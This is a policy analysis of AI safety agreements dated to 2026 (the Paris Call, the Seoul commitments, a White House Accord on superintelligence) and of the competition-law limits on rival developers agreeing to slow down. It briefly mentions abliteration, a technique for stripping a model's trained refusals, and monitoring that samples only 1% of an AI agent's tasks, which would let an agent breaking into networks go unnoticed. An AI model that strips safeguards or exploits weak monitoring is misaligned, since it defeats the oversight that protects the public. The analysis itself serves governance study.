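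A signatory that later acted against a principle would have to explain why it departed from its own text, while a company that only attended could say it had welcomed a contribution to the debate. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, described the principles in roughly those terms. In Head Topics' *King Charles and Tech Giants Set Out 10 Human-Centred AI Principles* (2026), he praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to deeper human questions.

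Even with signatures, compliance with the principles would be difficult to check. The National quotes the principle that "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Suppose a bank runs a customer service chatbot on a developer's model, and a fraudster tricks the chatbot into revealing account details. The developer might accept 10% of the responsibility while the bank thinks the developer should accept 90%, and both could cite the principle. It doesn't require any particular act, such as paying compensation, so there is no agreement on what counts as a breach or what evidence to look for.

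Another principle requires AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design". Transparency is the easiest of these qualities to check, because outsiders can see what a developer publishes about a model. But the principle sets no minimum for disclosure, so one page of general description would count as transparency, as would a hundred pages of test results.

Humans should also retain responsibility for the most consequential decisions. This is closer to being observable, since an organisation can record who approved a decision. But the records would usually stay inside the organisation, and the parties would first have to agree which decisions are consequential enough. A hospital's choice of treatment probably is, but a bank's refusal of a loan is harder to classify.

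So all three fail the test for a verifiable commitment. This is not surprising, because the King told his guests that the principles were never meant to be the final word. According to IT-Online, Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers now had to turn them into responsible practice, which for him includes being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. The chatbot example shows why this clarity would add substantially to the principles.

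### What the Paris Call contains and who signed it

Official copies of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security list different signatories. Libnanews reported a count of seven companies, which is easy to reconcile with the count of ten. ABC Color reported that executives from seven companies attended the meeting, in person or by video, among about 50 participants. Ten companies signed, so at least three did so without an executive at the meeting.

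The list of governments is harder to establish because the published copies differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, while the Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine.

| | Canadian copy, 9 November | Dutch copy, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
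| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI, Domyn | The same companies without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |
| "Verification" among the urgent priorities | No | Yes |

Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain may have joined after the first list came out, since the statement is still open to endorsements, according to the Canadian page. But the nine governments on the Dutch list are exactly the nine whose leaders attended, including France, so the Dutch ministry may have copied the attendance list by mistake. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan as an endorser, which favours the first explanation for Japan at least. It is unclear why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is missing from the Dutch copy. The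 best-supported count for the day of the meeting is six governments and ten companies.

The ten companies also cover less of the frontier than a reader might assume. Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models, Synthesia makes AI video and Black Forest Labs is best known for generating images. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the American or Chinese governments, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

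The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the host, the Élysée, includes "verification" in a list of areas where the participants wanted immediate results. The version Canada published does not include the word, and it isn't clear whether someone added it late or removed it before Canada published the text. The difference matters little, because the word occurs in a summary of the discussion and the signatories did not set up any check on whether they keep the Call.

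The commitments that follow are more specific than the Dumfries House Principles. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository. Anyone will be able to check whether the repository exists, but Libnanews noted that the Élysée's communiqué gave no timetable, so a signatory can always say the work is still under way. Each signatory also apparently decides for itself which findings are sensitive.

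Several other clauses have qualifications that probably helped the parties agree. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already invites outside evaluators can continue as before, and one that doesn't can argue that a new arrangement would be inconsistent with its existing practices. Without the second qualification, the clause would have required at least some companies to change their practices.

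The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised. This requires nothing of a developer in a country with no such standards, but the wording allows governments with different systems to sign. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

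In the text, developers "commit" to disclose known risks and to put in place mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They only "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can attempt abliteration, so a firm duty to prevent it would be hardest on companies that publish their weights, such as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs. The drafters may have softened the verb for these companies, though only the drafting history could confirm this. The signatories also agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with alerts between companies and governments.

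CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The shutdown commitment supports his point, because an engineer with access could test it but nobody has the job of doing so.

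### Chinese developers

The Chinese government signed at Bletchley in 2023 and in Paris in 2025, and MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul commitments the same month as the Paris summit. Chinese participation then declined. No Chinese company was among the eleven signatories in New Delhi, and neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese developer has signed the Paris Call. The six companies at the Buckingham Palace launch were all American or American-owned. It is unclear whether the hosts of the last two invited any Chinese company.

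In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments on subjects such as safety tests and transparency through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. Chinese and American developers have now made promises on similar subjects, but in separate texts. Neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI has standing under its own text to ask the other for an explanation. If each would take precautions only when the other did, separate texts don't give either much reassurance.

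Governments can also engage China bilaterally. According to Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance*, President Xi and President Macron issued a joint statement describing the risks of AI as global and favouring flexible governance. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, took part in the drafting. No developer promised anything in the statement, but it shows that the host of the Paris Call had already agreed with Beijing on language about AI governance.

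Beijing also holds meetings with its own companies. The Business Standard opinion column *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* relays reports that China's Ministry of Commerce brought in major technology companies to examine possible export restrictions on their best models. The ministry can impose the outcome of those sessions, so they are not convenings in the sense used here. But they suggest that a Chinese developer would want its government's approval before accepting an invitation from a foreign king or president.

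### Whether wide participation costs precision

A simple model suggests that the agreed text gets weaker as more parties join. Suppose every party has a veto, and each has a limit on how strict a clause it will accept, somewhere between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. The agreed clause can be only as strict as the lowest limit, which averages 1/(n+1) for n independent parties. That gives 0.33 for two parties, 0.14 for six and 0.03 for 28. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect.

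The record fits the argument only partly.

| Text | Parties | Most checkable promise |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Joint research, with no date |
| New Delhi company commitments, 2026 | 11 companies and organisations | Usage statistics by the next summit |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 6 governments and 10 companies | Standardised publication of evaluation findings, with no date |
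| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | At least 6 companies took part | None |

The text with the fewest known companies is even vaguer than the one with the most parties. The Dumfries House process aimed at principles from the start, so having few companies did not make them precise. In New Delhi, eleven signatories agreed to a deadline because developers give up little by providing usage statistics. Four texts would not settle whether having fewer parties makes a text more precise, even if they all showed the same pattern, and these four also differ in purpose and subject.

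Who joins probably matters more than how many join. A company that makes AI video can endorse a promise about loss of control without wanting to change the wording, whereas Google or the Chinese government might ask for a different clause. Of the six companies at Buckingham Palace, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed the more demanding Paris Call a month earlier. Google, Nvidia and Amazon had not, perhaps because they objected to its wording.

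Drafters can also limit how much wide participation weakens the text. The Paris Call assigns some duties to policy makers and others to developers, so a government does not have to weaken a promise that only companies will carry out. It also lets others join later. A small group can agree on a precise text first and invite the rest to accept it unchanged, but the most important rivals may never do so.

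### Whether principles lead to firmer promises

James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, called the launch "the beginning not the end of the AI story" and said the foundation would keep supporting international efforts on AI. The King hoped that the relationships formed would last and lead to quicker practical action. That hope is the best defence of a text that nobody can check, and it is plausible. A policy chief who has spent three months negotiating with her counterparts knows whom to call after an accident and has some idea which of them keep their word.

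The evidence that looser arrangements lead to firmer ones is suggestive at most. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit alone. Six months later, developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the next summit in the series, which Britain hosted with South Korea in Seoul. Canada and Britain later announced closer cooperation between their AI safety institutes, which ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* describes as building on the Bletchley Declaration. The Paris Call followed the Évian talks by less than five months. In each case a firmer arrangement followed a looser one, but the governments involved already wanted to work on AI safety and might have reached the firmer arrangement anyway.

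A 2017 meeting at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles for AI, and a California legislative resolution, available on LegiScan, recites them. Reciting them gave the principles more public standing but imposed no obligation on any developer.

The Paris summit of 2025 is evidence against the defence. According to Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, its closing statement commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, yet Britain and the United States, which had both backed the Bletchley text, refused to sign. Their officials presumably still knew their counterparts, but the two governments' priorities had changed, and good relations could not make up for that.

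The next test is the Manchester summit in November 2027, when Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI there, the planned Manchester Compact, but The National describes his government's aim as a regulatory "coalition of the willing". The two aims call for different drafts, because a coalition could start with the governments behind the Paris Call, while a global agreement needs the United States and China. Burnham attended both the Paris meeting and the Buckingham Palace launch. If the relationships formed at those events are as useful as their hosts hope, the companies that welcomed shared responsibility for "foreseeable harms" in 2026 should be willing to help define those harms in 2027.

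## How a commitment is worded so that it can be checked

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed at Seoul in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, rival developers promised to control the risks of their own models. Both texts offer lessons for drafting the planned Manchester Compact. Under the Seoul text, anyone can check whether a company has published its document by the deadline, but each company decides what its document will require. The Accord calls for outside auditors and board committees, but at first it had no dates.

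### Seven parts of a checkable promise

Suppose a developer made this promise:

> At least 14 days before Developer A releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, it will publish an outside evaluator's summary of the security tests on that model. If it releases such a model without the summary, it has broken this promise.

It meets the three conditions for a verifiable commitment because it specifies seven things:

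- Who acts: Developer A. If "the industry" promised to publish test results, each company could wait for the others.
- What act: publishing a summary, not just "taking security seriously".
- What triggers it: the planned release of a model above a stated size. If the promise covered "major" models, the developer could call its next one minor.
- By when: 14 days before release. Without a date, the developer could publish the summary long after customers had started to use the model.
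- What evidence: a summary by an outside evaluator. Otherwise the developer could just announce that the tests went well.
- Who sees it: the public. If only the developer's board received the summary, its rivals would learn nothing.
- What counts as failure: a release without the summary. If the promise didn't say so, the developer could call a missing summary a delay while its critics called it a breach.

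Even under this promise, a developer could train a model with slightly fewer operations than the limit, or use a larger one internally for a year, without having to publish.

The Bletchley summit shows why the date matters. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four major developers had agreed there, in November 2023, to open their systems for tests before deployment, though Infosecurity Magazine counted eight. Politico reported that by late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Unless the agreement set a date for the first test, those three could say they had not refused anything.

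It can also be hard to identify which company a commitment covers. Elon Musk signed the Accord for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, and the White House listed SpaceX among the companies at the follow-up meeting in December. A careful text would specify whether a promise covers a subsidiary or the whole group.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France, according to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). This is the easiest promise in the text to check, because it names the companies, the act and the deadline, and the published framework is itself the evidence. It was also an easy promise for some companies to keep, since the UK government said they would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already".

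The text sets no separate deadline for companies that join later. The UK government added further organisations to the list in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Those organisations had either three days to publish a framework or, on a more generous reading, no deadline.

The text is much less exact about what a framework must require. Each company should set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It should explain how it chose them, give specific examples and take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". The text also says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which nearly requires verifiability. But a company may base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimated risk, the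 safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

Suppose developer A sets its threshold at a model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, while developer B sets its threshold at a certain estimated probability of a mass-casualty attack. The same model could cross A's threshold but not B's. B could then release it while A held it back, and both would have kept the promise.

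The most demanding clause commits a developer "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't bring the risks below its thresholds. However, the developer chooses the thresholds, tests whether the model reaches them and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It may also change its approach later if it publicly explains the change and its reasons. A developer whose new model crosses a threshold in March could therefore raise the threshold in April, publish its reasons and release the model in May. Critics would struggle to show that it had broken the commitment as worded. An unannounced change would be a clearer breach, and anyone who had saved the old framework could prove it.

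Complying with this clause also leaves almost no evidence. If a developer abandons a dangerous model, outsiders see only that it released nothing. They can't tell whether the model was too dangerous, too expensive or not very good.

The companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The exceptions are reasonable in principle, since full publication could help attackers, but the text doesn't name anyone other than the company to weigh the commercial harm against the benefit to society. A developer that regards all its test results as commercially sensitive can therefore publish very little.

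A signatory should still share more detail with trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate". The text defines the home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. Anthropic would therefore share information with the US government and Zhipu.ai with the Chinese government, and neither government has to tell the other what it learns. This might reassure each government about its own companies, but it does little to help a developer decide whether to trust a foreign rival.

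One clause requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to the framework. Compliance is easy to check, but the clause requires almost nothing, because a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

Another clause, which says that companies will assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, could be much stronger if it specified evidence. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists information that a company could give the public or trusted partners before a large training run, including the expected start and end dates, the amount of computing, a description of the training data, the expected capabilities and risks, and the plan for monitoring the model as it develops. A reader who had the start date and a dated risk assessment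 could at least check which came first.

The text applies only to "frontier" models, which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition avoids a fixed numerical threshold that would soon be out of date. But a developer slightly behind the leaders could argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, so the commitments don't apply to it.

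### The White House Accord

The Accord is much shorter, a single page in most accounts, though Infosecurity Magazine described it as two. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for that company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

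The text, as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, describes four layers of controls and audits for each company:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (whether they behave as their developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack into technical systems.
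2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

A former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticises the Accord's verbs in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, and a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove them false. According to the negotiator, "will"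 appears only in the promise of regular meetings.

The criticism of the Accord's verbs is right about the drafting but goes slightly too far. In its closing lines, the Accord calls the controls and audits critical and adds that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", so a signatory that never hired an auditor could hardly claim that it had only expressed a belief. Still, the commitment would be clearer if the companies had written "will" beside each layer.

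The words "as intended" in the third layer are a bigger problem, because the auditor compares a control with the company's own plan, and the Accord sets no minimum for that plan. If a company intends its monitoring software to examine 1% of the tasks its models carry out, an auditor who confirms that it does so has found a control operating as intended, even if 1% is far too little to catch a model breaking into another company's network. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) complains more generally that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

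According to the National Law Review, the Accord also doesn't set qualifications for auditors, an independence standard, a test method or any duty to publish the results, and the government neither chooses nor approves the auditors. The Accord also doesn't specify what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, although her firm sells assessments of this kind and would probably benefit from a rule that requires accredited auditors.

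Commentators disagree about whether the Accord is clear. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* calls the industry's responsibilities "explicit and clear". In Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, objects that the Accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", or propose a way to measure them. They are probably looking at different parts of it. The Accord clearly states that a company needs a team, an auditor and a committee, but says little about what standard any of them should apply.

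Some signatories may not have had to change much. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised them before.

### The dates added in December

The original Accord had no firm deadlines, as The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) pointed out. On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies to set deadlines. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA quotes the White House statement on most of the new terms.

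By 31 December 2026, the companies agreed to:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety;
- announce how they will introduce internal technical controls.

By 31 January 2027:

- they "committed to having in place" minimum internal standards for their controls;
- each "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

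Neither deadline had passed when the White House published the timetable. Outsiders can start checking on 1 January. The announcement will be the easiest item to find, although the statement doesn't specify whether the companies will publish one plan or six. A company could hire an auditor without telling anyone, because the reported terms don't require it to name the firm.

The December announcement is also only a plan. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House sentence more fully than CNA does. In the fuller quotation, the companies owe "a roadmap and timeline" for the controls. A company could meet the December deadline with a roadmap that schedules its first control for 2029. Its board committee could then review compliance in January, before any new control existed.

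The words "will aim to" weaken the promise about board committees further. If a company promises that its committee will meet by 31 January, a meeting in March is a breach, but if it promises only to aim for that date, it can explain in March that two directors were travelling. A critic would then have to show that the company never really tried, which almost nobody can check because the emails that might show it are inside the company.

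There may have been a decent reason for the uncheckable wording. Independent directors don't take orders from the executives who negotiate with the White House, so an executive can't strictly promise that they will meet, but can promise to ask them to. A commitment that the company "will ask the committee to meet by 31 January, and publish the date on which it met" would have respected the directors' independence and left something to check.

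Some press reports dropped the softer wording. The News International wrote that the companies "must" hold the committee meeting, while the Brazilian report *EUA*, in Folha de Pernambuco, kept the original sense with "buscar realizar" (seek to hold). A reader who relied on the stronger version would wrongly conclude that a company that was late had broken its commitment.

### The two texts compared

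| Part | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Accord, September 2026 | Accord timetable, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | 16 named organisations, later 20 | 6 named companies | The same 6, with SpaceX listed instead of xAI |
| What act | Publish a framework, set thresholds, hold back a model whose risks stay too high | Run controls, empower a team, engage an auditor, designate a board committee | Form the team, hire the auditor, announce a plan, set minimum standards |
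| What triggers it | For holding back a model, the company's own threshold | Training and deploying frontier models | The calendar |
| By when | The framework by the next summit; no date for the rest | No date | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| What evidence | The framework and public updates | Reports by the auditor and the internal team | The announced plan; nothing specified for the rest |
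| Who sees it | The public, with exceptions; home governments "as appropriate" | The board committee | The public for the plan; not stated for the rest |
| What counts as failure | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Neither text defines what counts as failure, though readers can often work it out for promises with a date. A company with no framework on the day of the Paris summit had plainly missed the deadline. The missing definition matters more for promises about quality, such as "robust" controls, because a developer and its critics could argue indefinitely about whether the promise had been kept.

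The Accord is also weaker on who sees the evidence. Under the Seoul text, the public should at least receive a framework, while the Accord guarantees an auditor's report only to a committee of the audited company's own board. The Super Intelligence Force, the government body that President Trump announced on 4 October, could be an outside reader. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the Force will report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. That report is due on about 1 February 2027, a day after the second deadline, but the Force has no stated duty to check whether the companies met that deadline.

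### One clause rewritten

The Accord's third layer could become a checkable promise with wording like this:

> By 31 January 2027 the signatory will publish a list of its safety controls and the purpose of each. By 30 June each year, starting in 2027, it will publish an external auditor's report on them. The auditor will have earned less than 5% of its income over the previous two years from the signatory. For each listed control, the auditor will report how it tested the control and whether the control achieved its purpose. The signatory may remove only details that would help an attacker, and will mark each removal. If a report is late or omits a listed control, the signatory has broken this commitment.

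Each change would have a drawback for signatories. Fixed dates would prevent a company from postponing an awkward audit until after a big launch. Publishing the list would give rivals and attackers an idea of the company's defences. It would also tempt the company to keep the list short, since it could fail on any entry. A drafter could limit this by requiring at least one control for each danger that the Accord names.

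The limit on income would narrow the choice of auditor. A large accountancy firm would meet it easily, but a specialist evaluator with an annual income of $10 million would have to keep its income from each signatory below $500,000. Such specialists may well understand the models best, so a strict rule on independence could lead to a less expert audit. One clause can't ensure that auditors have enough access and independence.

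Testing each control against its purpose would probably be the most expensive change. A company that examines 1% of its models' tasks could pass an audit under the present wording, but the new wording would require it to show that 1% is enough to catch the behaviour it is looking for. It might then have to pay for a better system.

Publication would expose bad results to customers, rivals and anyone thinking of suing. The right to remove defined kinds of information before publication (a redaction right) would protect security details but not the company's reputation. Signatories might accept publication more readily if they had 60 days to fix a problem first, provided the report still described the problem. The final sentence would prevent a company that misses a date from calling the breach a matter of interpretation, without burdening a company that keeps the promise.

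### The case for vague wording

A text with those terms would have taken longer to negotiate and might have had fewer signatures. Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, and six competitors signed the Accord 17 days later. Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. The dates followed about nine weeks after the signing. This is some evidence that companies will accept firmer terms once they have made a public commitment, but it is only one case, and the White House was pressing them.

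Vague wording can also cover new technology more easily. The Seoul text refers to "severe risks" without listing them, so it can cover AI agents that break into other companies' systems, a danger that the Accord named 28 months later. A precise list from 2024 might have left that danger out. The Cato Institute also favours letting companies choose their own auditors, because a government licensing scheme could become too prescriptive and hold back innovation.

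These are good reasons to leave the methods open, but not the dates or the evidence. The National Law Review expects a duty to have effective controls and independent tests to stay useful much longer than a rule about how to build a model. A duty to publish the results by a certain day should last just as well. The Seoul drafters fixed a deadline for the frameworks but let each company decide how to measure risk. The December timetable, by contrast, uses its softest wording for a board meeting, even though new technology does not make a meeting harder to schedule.

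A commitment that leaves the method open lets a company choose an easy test. If the company has to publish its method with the result, other experts can point out that the test was easy, and the next version of the text can require a harder one. The Accord's signatories have left room for such a revision. According to Folha de Pernambuco, they agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and stressed the need for standards for auditing their internal controls.

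Requiring fixed dates and published evidence could deter the competing developers whose signatures matter most. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign even the vague text in September, but this is weak evidence about how wording affects who signs, since neither company is known to have objected to a particular clause.

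## What competition law allows rival developers to agree

A precise joint promise is easier to check, but it can be easier to attack in court. If several developers jointly promise not to release a certain kind of model before a certain date, they have agreed to restrict what they sell. Competition (antitrust) law exists largely to stop competitors from making such agreements.

### When an agreement is unlawful

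Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A voluntary, non-binding commitment can still fall under it, because courts look for a common understanding between competitors, which can be unwritten and unenforceable. Two chief executives who shook hands on a delay could therefore break the law.

Courts read the statute as forbidding only unreasonable restraints, and they judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If developers A and B funded joint research into how models deceive their testers, and each decided alone when to release its own models, a court would probably find little harm. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and limits on output, as unlawful in themselves (per se). If A and B agreed to each release only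 one model a year, a court that applied the per se rule would not consider whether the models were dangerous.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might put a coordinated pause in the per se category because it takes the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, thinks the choice of category would decide the case.

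Safety is a difficult defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not the developers' customers. But a company's lawyer has to consider that litigation could take years before any court accepts this argument, and that successful private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

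The developers could also cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), about television rights to college football. The Supreme Court didn't apply the per se rule to the colleges' limit on televised games, because a sports league can't exist without some joint rules, but it still struck the limit down. The need for joint rules would be a weaker argument for AI developers, who already sell their models without them.

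### Four kinds of agreement

The risk depends mostly on how much each developer still decides for itself.

| Agreement | What each developer still decides alone | Likely US treatment | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Everything about its products | Rule of reason | Low, if the information is technical |
| Common test methods | Whether and when to release | Rule of reason | Low to moderate |
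| Common release threshold | When to release a model that passes | Uncertain | Substantial |
| Joint slowdown | Little about its pace | Possibly per se unlawful | Highest |

If one developer finds thousands of fake accounts copying its model's answers to train an imitation (known as distillation), it can send a rival the technical signs to look for. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* lists such threat information among the safer things to share, along with incident reports and defensive techniques. Some risk remains. After Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on that case. But he said that AI collaboration was "something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). If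 the developer also told its rival that it was postponing a launch until it had stopped the copying, it would be sharing its release plans, which are commercially sensitive.

Rival developers that use a common test method can still draw different conclusions from the results. The main danger is to companies outside the agreement. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford a compulsory $5 million test, but the cost could keep a start-up out of the market. An antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

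The legal risk of a common release threshold depends heavily on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and the others pause work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. If each contracts separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is riskier but still defensible. A formal agreement to pause is the riskiest version, because one developer's failed test then stops another from selling its product.

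The Seoul commitments avoided most of this risk by letting each company choose its own threshold, though the drafters may have had other reasons for doing so.

Developers could agree to a **joint slowdown**, limiting the computing power they use, the training runs they start or their use of AI to build better AI. Felstead notes that the features that would make it work (firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating) would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Better detection therefore carries a legal risk, because the inspector's report that reassures B could be used as evidence in a lawsuit against both companies.

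Holland & Knight suggests that a court would see a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timeline, very differently from a promise to slow down together. The distinction holds, but only if each company actually sets its timeline independently.

### The carmakers who agreed not to compete on clean exhaust

The European Union has punished competitors for agreeing to limit technical progress, even though they fixed no prices. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler, which had revealed the cartel, paid no fine.

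The case concerned AdBlue, a liquid that diesel cars inject into their exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more of it can clean its exhaust better but needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. At regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the carmakers agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission found that they had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so.

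A pacing agreement would have almost the opposite purpose, since it would hold back a danger, while the carmakers held back a public benefit. But EU law prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", and a pacing agreement would do that, as the carmakers' agreement did. The developers would need to prove that their agreement met the conditions for an exemption, including that consumers received a fair share of the benefits and that the restriction was indispensable. A developer based in California could have to prove the same things, because EU law covers agreements that restrict competition in Europe wherever the parties make them.

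The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation raised no concern, including a standard design for the AdBlue filler neck and joint work on AdBlue dosing software. Common test methods for AI resemble these. A joint safety minimum also carries less legal risk if each developer remains free to exceed it. If developers A and B agree to test each model for at least 30 days, A can still test for 60 and advertise that. If they privately agree that neither will test for longer than 30 days, they are repeating what the carmakers did.

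### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. According to Holland & Knight, he proposed three steps:

1. Developers admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this alone, and it requires no agreement between competitors.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. For example, a model that can break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment checks before its developer could continue.
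3. Coordination extends to non-democratic governments, with inspections to verify that everyone complies.

The legal difficulty begins with the second step. Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wrote that they would need government support, "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the request was for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed variations of the proposal within hours.

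ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay of a model. A company that delays alone has no antitrust problem, but it gets no promise from its rivals in return.

Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that OpenAI had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, who compared this to cooperation on safety among airlines. OpenAI evidently thought it could hold these talks without a waiver, though Lehane is not reported to have said that a joint slowdown could also go ahead without one.

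Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could handle safety cooperation but offered to meet any developer with a concern. On 17 September, five days after the essay, he said that nobody had asked for a meeting.

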